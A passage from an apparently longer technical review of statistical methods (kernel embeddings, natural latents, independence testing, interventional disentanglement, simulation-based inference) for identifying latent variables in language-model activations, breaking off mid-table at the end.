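The method uses matrices of kernel values and recovers everything except the names of the classes, provided that the embeddings $\mu_h$ are linearly independent. A Gaussian kernel makes this condition easy to satisfy. For example, several bell curves on a line with equal widths and different centres have linearly independent embeddings, even though their means are single numbers and so cannot be linearly independent.

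Song and colleagues compared the kernel method with a mixture of Gaussians fitted by maximum likelihood. On synthetic data with two to eight classes, the Gaussian mixture did best when the classes were Gaussian, though the kernel method approached its performance as the sample grew. When some classes had skewed distributions, the kernel method was consistently better. They also tried 30 datasets of cell measurements from a lymphoma collection, splitting the five numbers recorded for each cell into three views. The kernel method did better on most of these datasets but much worse on those where the views were clearly dependent within a class.

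Applying Bayes' theorem to the recovered $\pi_h$ and $\mu_h$ gives a posterior over classes for a new document, so there is no encoder to train. The main obstacle for activations is the number of classes, $k$. Ten on–off properties give 1,024 classes, one for each combination. The sample size in the theoretical guarantee grows with $k^2$, which is already over a million in this case, and rare combinations increase it further.

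### Training an encoder without a decoder

Walker, Soulat and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Recognition-Parametrised Probabilistic Models*, keep the independence assumption but train a neural encoder. Their *recognition-parametrised model* has a prior $p(z)$ and, for each view, a network that outputs a distribution $f_j(z\mid x_j)$. It takes the distribution of each separate view straight from the data, so it needs no decoder. What it has to learn is how the views depend on one another, which it expresses as a weight:

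$$W(x_1,\dots,x_J)=\int p(z)\prod_j\frac{f_j(z\mid x_j)}{F_j(z)}\,dz .$$

Here $F_j(z)$ is the average of $f_j(z\mid x_j)$ over the dataset. The weight $W$ compares the probability that these views occur together to the probability that they would do so by chance. Training maximises the average of $\log W$, which is a likelihood objective, not a kernel distance.

Suppose there are two equally common classes and two views, and the encoder always assigns probability 0.9 to one class and 0.1 to the other. The pair's weight $W$ is 1.64 if the encoder favours the same class for both views and 0.36 if it favours different classes. An encoder that ignores its input gives every pair a weight of 1, so it scores worse than one that usually favours the same class for both views of a genuine pair. The objective therefore does not favour leaving the latent variable unused. Combining two views that agree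 also sharpens the posterior from 0.9 to 0.988.

In one experiment, each observation was a pair of MNIST images of the same digit, without labels. The encoder classified new digits with an average accuracy of 0.87 and reached 0.96 in four of ten runs. The best of three autoencoder baselines reached 0.77. Most failures came from runs in which the encoder mapped two digits to the same value of $z$.

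Other experiments show the advantage of dropping the decoder. In one, a ball's position affected the texture of an image without changing the mean or variance of any pixel. The recognition-parametrised model recovered the position well. With the best of three fitting methods, it left a median of 5% of the position's variance unexplained over 20 seeds. A variational autoencoder with the same encoder architecture missed nearly all of the variance. In another experiment, the views were video frames of three moving agents and distance readings from one of them, and the model learned to track that agent and ignore the others. Activations also contain much that a researcher doesn't care about, and a model trained with a reconstruction loss uses codes to represent all of it.

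*RAMP* (2026) extends the approach to several linked latent variables, again by likelihood.

### When two views are enough

Two images per digit were enough for Walker and colleagues because an image of a digit nearly always reveals the digit. The two detectors in the first example were less reliable, so they could not separate the models. If they were perfect, they would always agree, and no other pair of classes could produce perfect agreement.

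Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into a general theorem. They call $z$ a *natural latent* of the parts $x_1$ and $x_2$ if it meets two conditions:

- *mediation*: $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent given $z$;
- *redundancy*: each part on its own determines $z$.

Temperature is an example of a latent variable that several views share. In a gas at equilibrium, one can work out the temperature from any sizeable region, and the detailed states of two distant regions are independent once the temperature is known.

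By the theorem, any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. Intuitively, if both parts determine a variable, they share that information, and the mediator must contain all the information they share. Two natural latents of the same parts must therefore determine each other. If a person and a network make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and the person's concept is a natural latent of those parts, then the concept is a function of *any* latent variable that the network uses to explain their dependence. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that this is guaranteed only for a concept that each part determines. The network could use either $x_1$ or $x_2$ itself as its latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so the concept must be a function of each.

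The result tolerates small errors. If the mediation error is $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and the uncertainty about the redundant variable given each part is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, the mediator leaves at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about that variable. For example, the parts could be two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias, the mediator could be the bias, and the redundant variable could be whether heads or tails was in the majority in the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority, so the theorem guarantees that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

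The theorem determines the information in $z$ but not its coordinates, so it doesn't guarantee a readable code. If formality and hostility together form a natural latent, then so does the pair after the norm-dependent rotation, because that map is invertible. Separating formality from hostility requires more structure, such as some views that share only formality and others that share only hostility.

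Redundancy is also a strict requirement. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* considers a standard normal variable with 24 noisy measurements, each with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Using 23 of the measurements instead of all 24 loses 0.03 bits of information about the variable, but using only one loses 2.14 bits. Grouping the measurements into larger parts reduces the loss. If they are split into two halves of 12, using only one half loses 0.49 bits.

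A looser version of redundancy requires only that each part carry nearly all the information about $z$ that the parts carry together. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a mirror that fogs and skin that gets goose pimples at the same temperatures. Either observation gives as much information about the temperature as both, though neither reveals its exact value. The 2025 post argued that whenever such a variable exists, so does one that each part nearly determines. In the example, that variable is whether the temperature makes the mirror fog. The post's proof contained an invalid step. In *Redux*, Lorell (2026) gave a proof, checked in Lean, that the new variable's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the original, and contributors have since cut the factor to 96. With that factor, an initial error of 0.1 bits still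 gives a bound of 9.6 bits, which is useless unless the parts share more information than that. Numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is close to 2.

### Measuring dependence with a kernel

Mediation is a claim about independence, and kernels provide a way to measure that. The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The kernel for comparing two pairs is the product $k(x,x')\,l(y,y')$. In the notation of Song and colleagues, HSIC is the sum of the squared entries of $C_{xy}-\mu_x\otimes\mu_y$, a covariance between feature vectors. Given $n$ pairs, one can estimate it as

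$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac1{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where $K$ and $L$ are the matrices of kernel values for the two variables.

Let $x$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $y=x^2$. The ordinary covariance is 0 even though $x$ determines $y$. With Gaussian kernels of length scale 1, the average kernel value is 0.5269 between two draws from the joint distribution, 0.5223 between two draws from the independent one, and 0.5177 between one draw from each, so HSIC is $0.5269+0.5223-2\times0.5177=0.0138$. HSIC with these kernels is zero only when the variables are independent. A researcher can shuffle the $y$ values many times and recompute HSIC each time to judge whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce.

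Mediation requires $x$ and $y$ to be independent *given $z$*, which is harder to test. If $z$ takes only a few values, one can compute HSIC separately for each. If $z$ is continuous, no two samples have the same $z$, so any test has to pool samples with similar values. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that, for continuous $z$, any test that can detect some dependence at a given sample size will also reject conditional independence too often for some distribution where it holds. In the paper's simulations, $x$ and $y$ depended on $z$ through an oscillating function. At 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples, some frequency of oscillation made the test wrongly reject conditional independence. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020) attributes the difficulty to the continuity of $z$ and shows that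 testing becomes possible if the distributions of $x$ and $y$ change smoothly with $z$.

Using an encoder adds a problem, because one has to condition on its code instead of the true $z$. In the room with the thermometers, suppose the code is the average of two readings. Given that average, either reading determines the other, so they appear completely dependent. Computing the code from a third thermometer avoids this, but the first two readings still have a correlation of 0.33 because a single reading is only a rough guide to the temperature. Computing it from all 98 other thermometers lowers the correlation to 0.01. A researcher should therefore compute the code from data outside the two views under test, and expect some leftover dependence even if the model is right.

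### What could serve as views in a network

A language model has several candidate views, but most fail one of the two conditions. The main difficulty is the *residual stream*, a running sum at each token to which every layer adds its output. A later layer's activation is the earlier one plus the outputs of the layers in between. The two activations therefore share thousands of coordinates of detail, and a $z$ that made them independent would need nearly as many coordinates as the activation itself.

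| Views | Independent given a short $z$? | Does each reveal $z$? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at two layers, same token | No, because of the residual stream | Usually |
| Attention heads in one layer | No, because they read the same residual streams | Sometimes |
| Distant tokens in one text | Doubtful, because attention copies information forward | Often, for topic or language |
| Separate passages of one document, run separately | More plausible | Only for properties of the whole document |

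Separate passages from one document seem the best views to start with. The model processes each passage without access to the others, so any dependence between their activations must come from the text. But the passages share an author, a subject, a period and the names of people, and $z$ has to account for all of these. A three-view method with a small $k$ would merge them into a few broad classes.

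*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) models how token positions depend on each other instead of assuming that they are independent given $z$. In its linear model, concepts influence one another both at the same moment and after a delay. The paper proves identifiability under its assumptions.

The discussion under *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* suggests finding a candidate variable in a model such as Llama by any available method, then checking whether it satisfies the two conditions for a natural latent. An encoder trained with any of the objectives described so far could supply the candidate.

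### Identifying variables from interventions

We can use views to find what parts of the data have in common, and interventions to find which latent variables can change separately, even when those variables influence one another. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) presents a method developed for genetics, where an experimenter can switch on a chosen gene in some cells and compare them with untreated ones. Measuring a cell destroys it, so the experimenter can't observe the same cell before and after the intervention.

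A *soft* intervention changes how a latent variable depends on its causes without necessarily cutting it off from them. Zhang and colleagues assume that:

- the observations are a polynomial function of the latent variables, of a kind that includes every linear function that loses no information;
- the latent variables fill out a region of their space, and are not confined to a surface within it;
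- each intervention acts on one latent variable, and every latent variable has at least one intervention, though the researcher need not know which goes with which;
- the effects of an intervention do not cancel out when one combines variables linearly.

Without interventions, the first two assumptions are enough to determine the number of latent variables and recover them up to a linear map. To find their causal order, one searches for a linear combination of the recovered variables whose distribution changes under interventions on only one target. Under the no-cancellation assumption, this combination must be a latent variable that none of the others cause. Setting it aside and repeating the search gives the rest of the order.

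An intervention's effects on two latent variables can easily cancel in a linear combination of them. Let $u_1$ be standard normal and let $u_2$ equal $u_1$ plus independent standard normal noise. One intervention raises $u_1$ by 1, which also raises $u_2$ by 1 and leaves $u_2-u_1$ unchanged. The other raises $u_2$ directly. Someone who sees only mixtures of the variables could mistake $u_2-u_1$ for the cause and $u_2$ for its effect, reversing the causal direction. If $u_2$ instead depends on $u_1^2$, and the first intervention changes the variance of $u_1$, it changes the distribution of every linear combination that includes $u_2$.

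Under a further condition that rules out certain accidental independences, the theorem determines which interventions share a target and the full causal graph between the latent variables, up to relabelling. It also implies that one can predict the effects of untested combinations of interventions. But it does not recover each latent variable. If $u_1$ influences $u_2$, replacing $u_2$ with $u_1+u_2$ gives another model that fits all the data, because soft interventions leave the influence in place.

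### Matching interventional distributions with the MMD

Zhang and colleagues train a variational autoencoder whose decoder has two stages. The codes are independent noise terms, one for each latent variable. The first stage is a causal model that turns the noise into latent variables, and the second maps these variables to observations. A separate network takes the label of an intervention as input and outputs a target variable and the size of a shift.

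To use the interventional data, the method encodes untreated cells, applies the shift inside the causal model and decodes the result. This gives simulated treated cells, which the MMD compares with the real ones. The full loss sums these MMDs over all interventions and adds reconstruction error, the usual per-input penalty and a penalty on the number of causal links. The MMD suits the problem because it compares two groups of cells without matching them one to one. It acts on the data here, unlike the penalties in earlier sections, which acted on codes.

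The experiment used measurements of the activity of 5,000 genes in 8,907 untreated human cells and 99,590 treated ones. Each treatment switched on one or two of 105 genes. The model had 105 latent variables and was trained only on untreated cells and cells with single-gene treatments. The table gives the average $R^2$ of its predictions.

| Treatment | All 5,000 genes | 20 most affected genes |
|---|---|---|
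| One gene (105 treatments, all used in training) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Two genes (112 pairs, none used in training) | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The last column is more informative because genes that barely respond are easy to predict. An $R^2$ of 0.88 on unseen pairs is good evidence that the model generalises, although for some pairs it generated the wrong subpopulation of cells. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two genes in those pairs may interact.

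The evidence that the latent variables are correct is weaker, because nobody knows the true ones and a model can predict well with the wrong ones, as the example of $u_1+u_2$ shows. Reducing the number of latent variables until each had an intervention left seven groups of genes. The learned graph between these groups included two links that the original study had reported.

### Edited prompts and patched activations

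In a language model, activations on ordinary prompts could take the place of untreated cells, and each treatment could be a type of edit, such as making the text more formal or more hostile. The edited prompts need not be versions of the ordinary ones, but if they are, the pairs provide information that cell data cannot. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses the differences between paired activations and assumes that each difference involves only a few concepts.

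The weakest assumption is that each edit targets a single latent variable. Making a text more formal, for example, usually makes it longer and changes its vocabulary, so it shifts several latent variables at once. Covering every latent variable is also hard, because people can only write edits for properties they have already thought of. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, in their setting, having an intervention for every variable requires already knowing something about each. A large and varied set of edits would help, since the method can identify which edits share a target.

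One can also intervene inside the network by *activation patching*, which replaces one component's activation with its value on another input. Like rewriting a prompt, this can change more than one latent variable. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect combines the component's own contribution with its interactions with other components. A patch can also produce a combination of activations that never occurs on real text. The function from latent variables to activations may not hold for that combination, and minimising the MMD would then train the model to fit an artefact of the patch.

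Work on small networks suggests that recovery may be partial even in a favourable case. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) looked for causal variables in a network trained on a divisibility task, where the candidate concepts were known. The factors it found had an average correlation of 0.80 with one concept. Agreement with two others was weaker, at 0.55 and 0.32 on a measure where negative controls scored at most 0.14. A low score is hard to interpret because the network may have solved the task with a heuristic that does not use the concept.

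## Learning posterior embeddings from simulated data

Related pairs, views and interventions all put constraints on a generative model that nobody has written down. If a researcher can write one down, or is willing to learn one, an encoder can train on simulated data, where the true latent variables are known. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $z$ from the prior.
2. Simulate an observation $x$ from $p(x\mid z)$.
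3. Repeat until there are enough pairs.
4. Fit a regression that predicts chosen features of $z$, such as $z$ and $z^2$, from $x$.

The researcher then applies the fitted regression to real observations. This works because least squares estimates the average of the target given $x$, which has the smallest mean squared error of any function of $x$. When the target is a feature of $z$ and the pairs come from the model, that average is the feature's posterior mean. The researcher doesn't have to compute the integral in Bayes' theorem, and the posterior can have any shape.

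### Uncertainty and several modes

Let $z$ be standard normal and let $x$ be $z$ plus independent standard normal noise. With enough simulations, the regression for $z$ approaches $x/2$ and the regression for $z^2$ approaches $x^2/4+1/2$. At $x=2$ these limits are 1 and 1.5, so the posterior variance is $1.5-1^2=0.5$. An encoder that outputs only the mean would also give 1, but its output would not show that the true value is more than 0.48 away half the time.

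Now let $x=z^2$ with no noise. If $x=4$, then $z$ is 2 or −2 with equal probability. A regression on the feature $z$ alone predicts 0 for this $x$ and for every other, which hides both possible values. Adding $z^2$ gives a variance of 4, so the uncertainty is now visible, but a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4 would give the same two numbers. Gaussian bumps (with length scale 1) tell the two apart:

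| Feature of $z$ | Average if $z$ is 2 or −2 | Average if $z$ is normal with variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0 | 0 |
| $z^2$ | 4 | 4 |
| bump centred at 0 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| bump centred at 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Text can be ambiguous in the same way. "Nice work" may be sincere or sarcastic, and a point encoder trained on squared error would assign it an intermediate hostility score, which is wrong in either case.

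### The conditional mean embedding

A kernel supplies an infinitely long list of such features. The *conditional mean embedding* is the average feature vector of $z$ given $x$,

$$\mu(x)=\mathbb E[k(z,\cdot)\mid x],$$

which is the kernel mean embedding of the posterior. Its inner product with any function $f$ in the kernel's space is the posterior average of $f$.

Grünewälder, Lever and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional mean embeddings as regressors*, showed that an estimator already in use solves a regression problem. Given $n$ simulated pairs, it minimises

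$$\frac1n\sum_i\lVert k(z_i,\cdot)-\mu(x_i)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\mu\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets a penalty on complicated functions. The solution is a *kernel ridge regression*:

$$\hat\mu(x)=\sum_i\beta_i(x)\,k(z_i,\cdot),\qquad \beta(x)=(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}k_x .$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel similarities between the simulated observations, and $k_x$ contains their similarities to the new observation $x$. On average over many simulations, the first term of the loss equals the mean squared MMD between the estimated and true posteriors, plus a constant. This term is therefore also an MMD objective, but it compares the two posteriors separately for each $x$, whereas the autoencoder penalty compared only the pooled codes with the prior.

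To illustrate the formula with three simulations, suppose again that $x=z^2$, with simulated values $z=2$, $-2$ and 1, so that $x=4$, 4 and 1. With a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1 on $x$ and $n\lambda=0.1$, the weights for a new observation $x=4$ are 0.476, 0.476 and 0.0005. The estimated embedding has two equal bumps, at 2 and −2, as it should. Applying the same weights to $z_i^2$ gives 3.81 instead of 4, because the penalty shrinks the weights so that they sum to only 0.95.

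The weights need not sum to 1 and can be negative, as Shimizu, Fukumizu and Sejdinovic (2024) note in *Neural-Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings*. An estimate may therefore not correspond to any probability distribution, though it still yields approximate averages. Grünewälder and colleagues proved that the error falls nearly as fast as $\log(n)/n$, whereas earlier work had guaranteed only $n^{-1/4}$. But Muandet and colleagues point out that this analysis assumes a finite-dimensional feature space for the output, so it doesn't cover a Gaussian kernel on $z$.

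The matrix $K$ has a row for every simulation, so inverting it soon becomes expensive. One remedy is to learn a short feature vector of $x$ with a neural network and invert a matrix with one row per feature, as *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2026) does for causal inference. Shimizu and colleagues remove the inversion altogether. They fix $M$ points $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_M$ in the space of $z$ and train a network to output a weight $w_a(x)$ for the bump at each one. For a single pair the loss is

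$$-2\sum_a k(z,\eta_a)\,w_a(x)+\sum_{a,b}k(\eta_a,\eta_b)\,w_a(x)\,w_b(x).$$

This method beat several standard networks for estimating conditional distributions on three synthetic problems, one of them with two modes, using 5,000 training points for each. All their density experiments predicted a one-dimensional quantity, so they give little evidence of how well the method would work for a $z$ with ten coordinates.

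In the same experiments, a rival kernel method did poorly when its output length scale was set from the median distance between points, and became competitive only at 0.1, a value found by trial and error. One can choose $\lambda$ and the kernel on $x$ by the loss on held-out simulations, but not the kernel on $z$, because changing that kernel changes the loss itself. With a very long length scale, all the bumps are nearly identical, so the loss is close to zero even though the embedding contains almost no information about the posterior. Shimizu and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each bump to have area 1, which lets them train the length scale along with the network.

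Much current work uses *neural posterior estimation*, which trains a network to output a full probability density for $z$ instead of an embedding. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) gives the general method of minimising any score that is best on average only when the predicted distribution is the true posterior. The kernel loss is such a score if the kernel is characteristic. A density is easier to sample from and plot than an embedding, but the researcher has to choose a family of densities.

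### Kernel Bayes' rule

The regression gives the posterior under the prior used in the simulations. Suppose half of the simulated texts are hostile but only 2% of the texts in the real corpus are. If the encoder's output for a passage is a 90% probability of hostility, the odds are 9 to 1. Correcting for the rarity of hostile texts in the real corpus multiplies those odds by 0.02/0.98, which lowers the probability to 16%.

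*Kernel Bayes' rule* makes this correction on embeddings. It takes the embedding of the new prior and a set of pairs $(z_i,x_i)$, and returns the embedding of the new posterior. In the original version (Fukumizu and coauthors, 2013), the weights could be negative, which made a matrix inversion unstable. *Importance Weighting Approach in Kernel Bayes' Rule* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much more common each $z_i$ is under the new prior than in the simulations, sets any negative estimates to zero, and multiplies each pair's loss by the result.

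In their test on normal variables, with 200 pairs, the new rule predicted posterior means more accurately than the original. Surprisingly, the estimated ratios also worked better than the true ones, probably because they are smoother and so add less noise. The convergence proof requires the ratio to be bounded, but it is unbounded even for two normal priors with equal variances and different means.

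Xu and colleagues also tracked the direction an agent was facing in a 3D game, using images of 5,184 numbers each, about the size of an activation. The new rule did about as well as an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, when it used a fixed kernel on the images, and better when it used features learned by a neural network. This suggests that a fixed kernel on raw activations would also be a poor choice, although the training data in this experiment included the true directions. *From Embedding to Control* (2025) builds on kernel Bayes' rule to control systems of several interacting objects.

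### The distributed distributional code Helmholtz machine

There is usually no generative model of activations to simulate from. Vértes and Sahani (2018), in *Flexible and accurate inference and learning for deep generative models*, learn one together with the inference network, here called a *recognition network*. They start from the *Helmholtz machine* of 1995, which trains in two alternating phases. In the *sleep phase*, the current generative model simulates pairs of latents and data, and the recognition network trains on them. In the *wake phase*, the recognition network processes real data, and its outputs are used to update the generative model.

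The original recognition network gave each binary latent variable a probability of its own, so it could not express that two variables are linked once $x$ is known. Vértes and Sahani's network outputs the posterior averages of several hundred random features,

$$T_i(z)=\sigma(w_i^\top z+b_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function and the $w_i$ and $b_i$ are random. This is a finite relative of the conditional mean embedding, and they note that infinitely many features would lead to a kernel embedding. They call the list of averages a *distributed distributional code*, a term from neuroscience. Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, review it as one of three leading proposals for how neurons might represent probabilities.

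The wake phase doesn't require recovering a density from these averages, which would be hard. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the posterior average of the gradient of $\log p(x,z)$. During the sleep phase, the method fits coefficients that approximate the required functions of $z$ as weighted sums of the features $T_i$. In the wake phase, applying the same coefficients to the network's outputs approximates the required averages.

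A model with one parameter shows why the posterior has to be accurate. Let $x=bz$ plus standard normal noise, with $b$ currently set to 1. The derivative of $\log p(x,z)$ with respect to $b$ is $xz-bz^2$. For $x=2$, the posterior averages of $z$ and $z^2$ are 1 and 1.5, as in the first example, so the average derivative is $2\times1-1.5=0.5$, which equals the slope of the log-likelihood. An overconfident encoder with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 would give 0.75. If the real data came from $b=1$, the correct updates would average zero over the dataset, but the overconfident ones would average 0.25 and push $b$ away from its correct value.

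Vértes and Sahani tested for this kind of drift. They generated 25 two-dimensional datasets from a model with two layers of latent variables, started every method at the true parameters, and trained until convergence. Their method stayed significantly closer to the data, by MMD, than a variational autoencoder or an *importance-weighted autoencoder*, which refines its approximate posterior with several weighted samples. The variational autoencoder lost both the heavy tails of the data and the correlation between latent variables. Starting at the true parameters isolates the harm done by poor inference, but it doesn't show whether the method would find those parameters from a different starting point.

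On 16 × 16 patches of natural images, they compared their method with the importance-weighted autoencoder at five model sizes. The MMD between generated and real patches was between 0.003 and 0.039 for their method and between 0.075 and 0.247 for the autoencoder. On MNIST, with three layers of 200 binary latent variables, the MMD was 0.0006 for their method and 0.002 for VIMCO, a method designed for discrete variables. All these figures measure how well generated data match real data. Only the experiment on synthetic data examined the latent variables directly, and there the posterior for an example data point closely matched the one under the true model.

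### Amortised learning by wake-sleep

If the wake phase needs only a gradient, one can regress that gradient on $x$ without estimating the posterior. *Amortised Learning by Wake-Sleep* (Wenliang, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach. "Amortised" means that one fitted function serves every observation. In the one-parameter model, the sleep phase would compute $xz-z^2$ for each simulated pair and fit a regression to predict it from $x$. At $x=2$, the prediction would be 0.5.

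The gradient has one coordinate per parameter, so predicting it directly takes a lot of computation for a large model. Wenliang and colleagues instead predict the single number $\log p(x,z)$ by kernel ridge regression and differentiate the prediction with respect to the parameters, keeping the simulated pairs fixed, which gives the same result as predicting the gradient directly. The method only requires sampling from the model and differentiating $\log p(x,z)$, so the latent variables may be discrete, continuous or confined to a circle.

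Two of their experiments are relevant to interpretation. In one, they made artificial image patches by linearly mixing independent, heavy-tailed variables. In this setting, linear ICA, the variables are identifiable from the data, and the method recovered the mixing directions visibly better than a variational autoencoder did. In the other, the data were striped patches at evenly spread orientations, and the latent variable was an angle. Changing the learned angle by a fixed amount rotated the stripes by a nearly fixed amount. A variational autoencoder built for circular variables failed to learn the patterns at all.

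They also trained image generators on six datasets. Their method had the best Fréchet Inception Distance among likelihood-based methods on three of them, including CIFAR-10.

This training produces a generative model but no encoder. When Wenliang and colleagues needed latent values to remove noise from digits, they searched for the most probable $z$ for each image. Computing a conditional mean embedding takes less computation. The regression weights depend only on $x$, so applying them to the simulated $z_i$ instead of the log-probabilities gives this embedding.

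The computation required for kernel regression limits the number of simulations per step, and the estimated gradient can only be a combination of the gradients at those simulated pairs. The regression also trains on simulated data but must work on real data, which may look very different early in training. Wenliang and colleagues start with a lot of noise in the decoder so that the simulations cover the real data, and they acknowledge that more principled remedies may do better.

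### Errors in the generative model

An encoder trained on simulations infers whatever variables the assumed model contains. Haefner and colleagues make the same point about brains, which cannot independently access the true values of intermediate latent variables and must rely on observations and a model.

If the decoder is flexible and learned, the full identification problem returns. Under a standard normal prior, the wake phase cannot rule out a decoder that first applies the norm-dependent rotation to its input. An encoder trained on that decoder's simulations would infer scrambled variables with perfectly calibrated uncertainty.

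A wrong fixed model can also make the encoder overconfident. In the room with a hundred thermometers, the assumed model gave each an independent error, and the posterior standard deviation was 0.2 °C. If the logger also adds a common error to all the readings each hour, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the correct posterior standard deviation is 0.9 °C, but an encoder trained on the old simulations still outputs 0.2 °C. With 4,000 thermometers it would output 0.03 °C, and the correct figure would still be 0.9 °C. Activations have thousands of coordinates and surely share causes that a simple model leaves out, so this overconfidence is a serious danger.

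Real observations may also fall outside the range of the simulations. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a flood simulator calibrated on historical storms. Given data from a rare Category 5 storm, a network trained on the simulator's output may confidently infer parameters that reproduce the flood poorly. Older methods that evaluate the likelihood directly tend to fail less badly. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that, with enough data, these methods settle on the parameters that bring the wrong model closest to the truth.

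Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, use a conditional mean embedding to limit errors caused by outliers. Their inference network takes a short summary of a whole dataset as input. A second network learns from the simulations to predict the average random features of the *data* given that summary. For a real dataset, they adjust the summary until the predicted features are as close as possible to the observed ones, then pass it to the inference network. Because the kernel is bounded, a few outliers have little influence on the match.

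They tested this on simulated 1,024-pixel electron-microscope images of a protein, with up to half of the images in a dataset replaced by pure noise. The adjustment made estimates of the protein's shape substantially more accurate. It did less well on an epidemic model with delayed weekend reporting, where another method that models the errors explicitly outperformed it. Each dataset contained 100 observations with the same underlying parameters, so the method might suit a property shared by a whole document's activations, but not one that varies from token to token. It also doesn't fix a model with the wrong structure, a problem that no method fully solves, according to the 2025 review.

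*UniCog* (2026) assumes that a latent vector generates a language model's activations but treats their likelihood as intractable, because the language model passes through discrete tokens between one activation and the next. It therefore models the output text instead. To simulate activations, one could make the cruder assumption that they are linear mixtures of heavy-tailed variables plus noise. Before using an encoder trained on such simulations, a researcher should at least compute the MMD between simulated and recorded activations. A large MMD would rule out the linear model, which could still be wrong even if the MMD is small.

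The language model can also serve as part of its own simulator. One would choose a level of hostility $z$, write or generate a text to match, run the model on it and record the activation $x$. This uses the real network instead of a guess about how $z$ produces activations, and regressing features of $z$ on $x$ then gives a probe that outputs a whole posterior. Kernel Bayes' rule can correct for hostile texts being too common in the simulations, but it requires $p(x\mid z)$ to be the same for simulated and real texts. This assumption could fail if hostile texts written to order differ from those people write in anger. Like edited prompts, the approach covers only properties that people have already thought of.

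## Choosing the kernel when activations have thousands of dimensions

A small MMD between simulated and recorded activations is evidence that they match only if the kernel could have detected a difference. With some kernels, the MMD can be zero even when the distributions differ, and more data doesn't help. With a characteristic kernel, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical, but in thousands of dimensions most differences raise it so little that sampling noise hides them. In both cases, an encoder trained with the kernel can be wrong in ways that barely change the loss.

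### Kernels that ignore higher moments

With a linear kernel, the MMD compares only means. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) point out in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* that statisticians already use this statistic to test for a difference in means. With a polynomial kernel of degree $p$, the MMD compares moments only up to order $p$.

Suppose a coordinate is zero 99% of the time and otherwise equals 10 or −10 with equal probability. Its mean is 0, its variance is 1 and its third moment is 0, as for a standard normal variable. A polynomial kernel of degree three therefore gives an MMD of zero between the two distributions. Their fourth moments are 100 and 3, so a kernel of degree four can distinguish them in one dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, though, a kernel of degree four compares about 12 trillion moments, and noise in the others can hide the few that differ.

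A Gaussian kernel compares moments of every order, but it suffers from the same dilution.

### Distances between high-dimensional vectors

Let $x$ and $y$ be independent standard normal vectors with 4,096 coordinates, a common size for an activation. Each coordinate adds 2 on average to the squared distance between them, with variance 8. The squared distance therefore has mean 8,192 and standard deviation $\sqrt{8\times4096}\approx181$, only 2.2% of the mean, so almost every pair of points is about the same distance apart.

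With a length scale of 1, the Gaussian kernel gives a typical pair of activations a similarity of $e^{-4096}$, or about $10^{-1779}$. A computer rounds this to zero, so each point is similar only to itself and the gradient vanishes. Gruber, Ziegler and Buettner (2024), in *Disentangling Mean Embeddings for Better Diagnostics of Image Generators*, note that the Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor per coordinate. The similarity is so small because it is the product of thousands of factors, even though each factor is moderate.

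The usual fix is the *median heuristic*, which sets the length scale to the median distance between points. With $\ell^2=8192$, a typical similarity is $e^{-1/2}\approx0.607$, with a standard deviation of 0.007. These numbers are usable, but they cover such a short stretch of the kernel's curve that the curve is nearly straight:

$$k(x,y)\approx e^{-1/2}\left[1-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2-8192}{2\times8192}\right].$$

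Now expand the squared distance as $\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2-2\langle x,y\rangle$ and substitute into the formula for the squared MMD. The constants and the squared norms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)\approx\frac{e^{-1/2}}{8192}\,\lVert m_P-m_Q\rVert^2,$$

where $m_P$ and $m_Q$ are the ordinary means. To first order, the Gaussian kernel does the same job as a linear one.

### What a finite sample can reveal

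The remaining terms depend on variances and higher moments, but they are tiny. The table compares a standard normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions with three altered versions of it, using the median length scale. With 1,000 samples per distribution, the standard error of the unbiased estimate is about $1.3\times10^{-5}$ when the two distributions are equal.

| Change | Squared MMD | In standard errors |
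|---|---|---|
| One coordinate's mean rises from 0 to 1 | $7.4\times10^{-5}$ | 5.5 |
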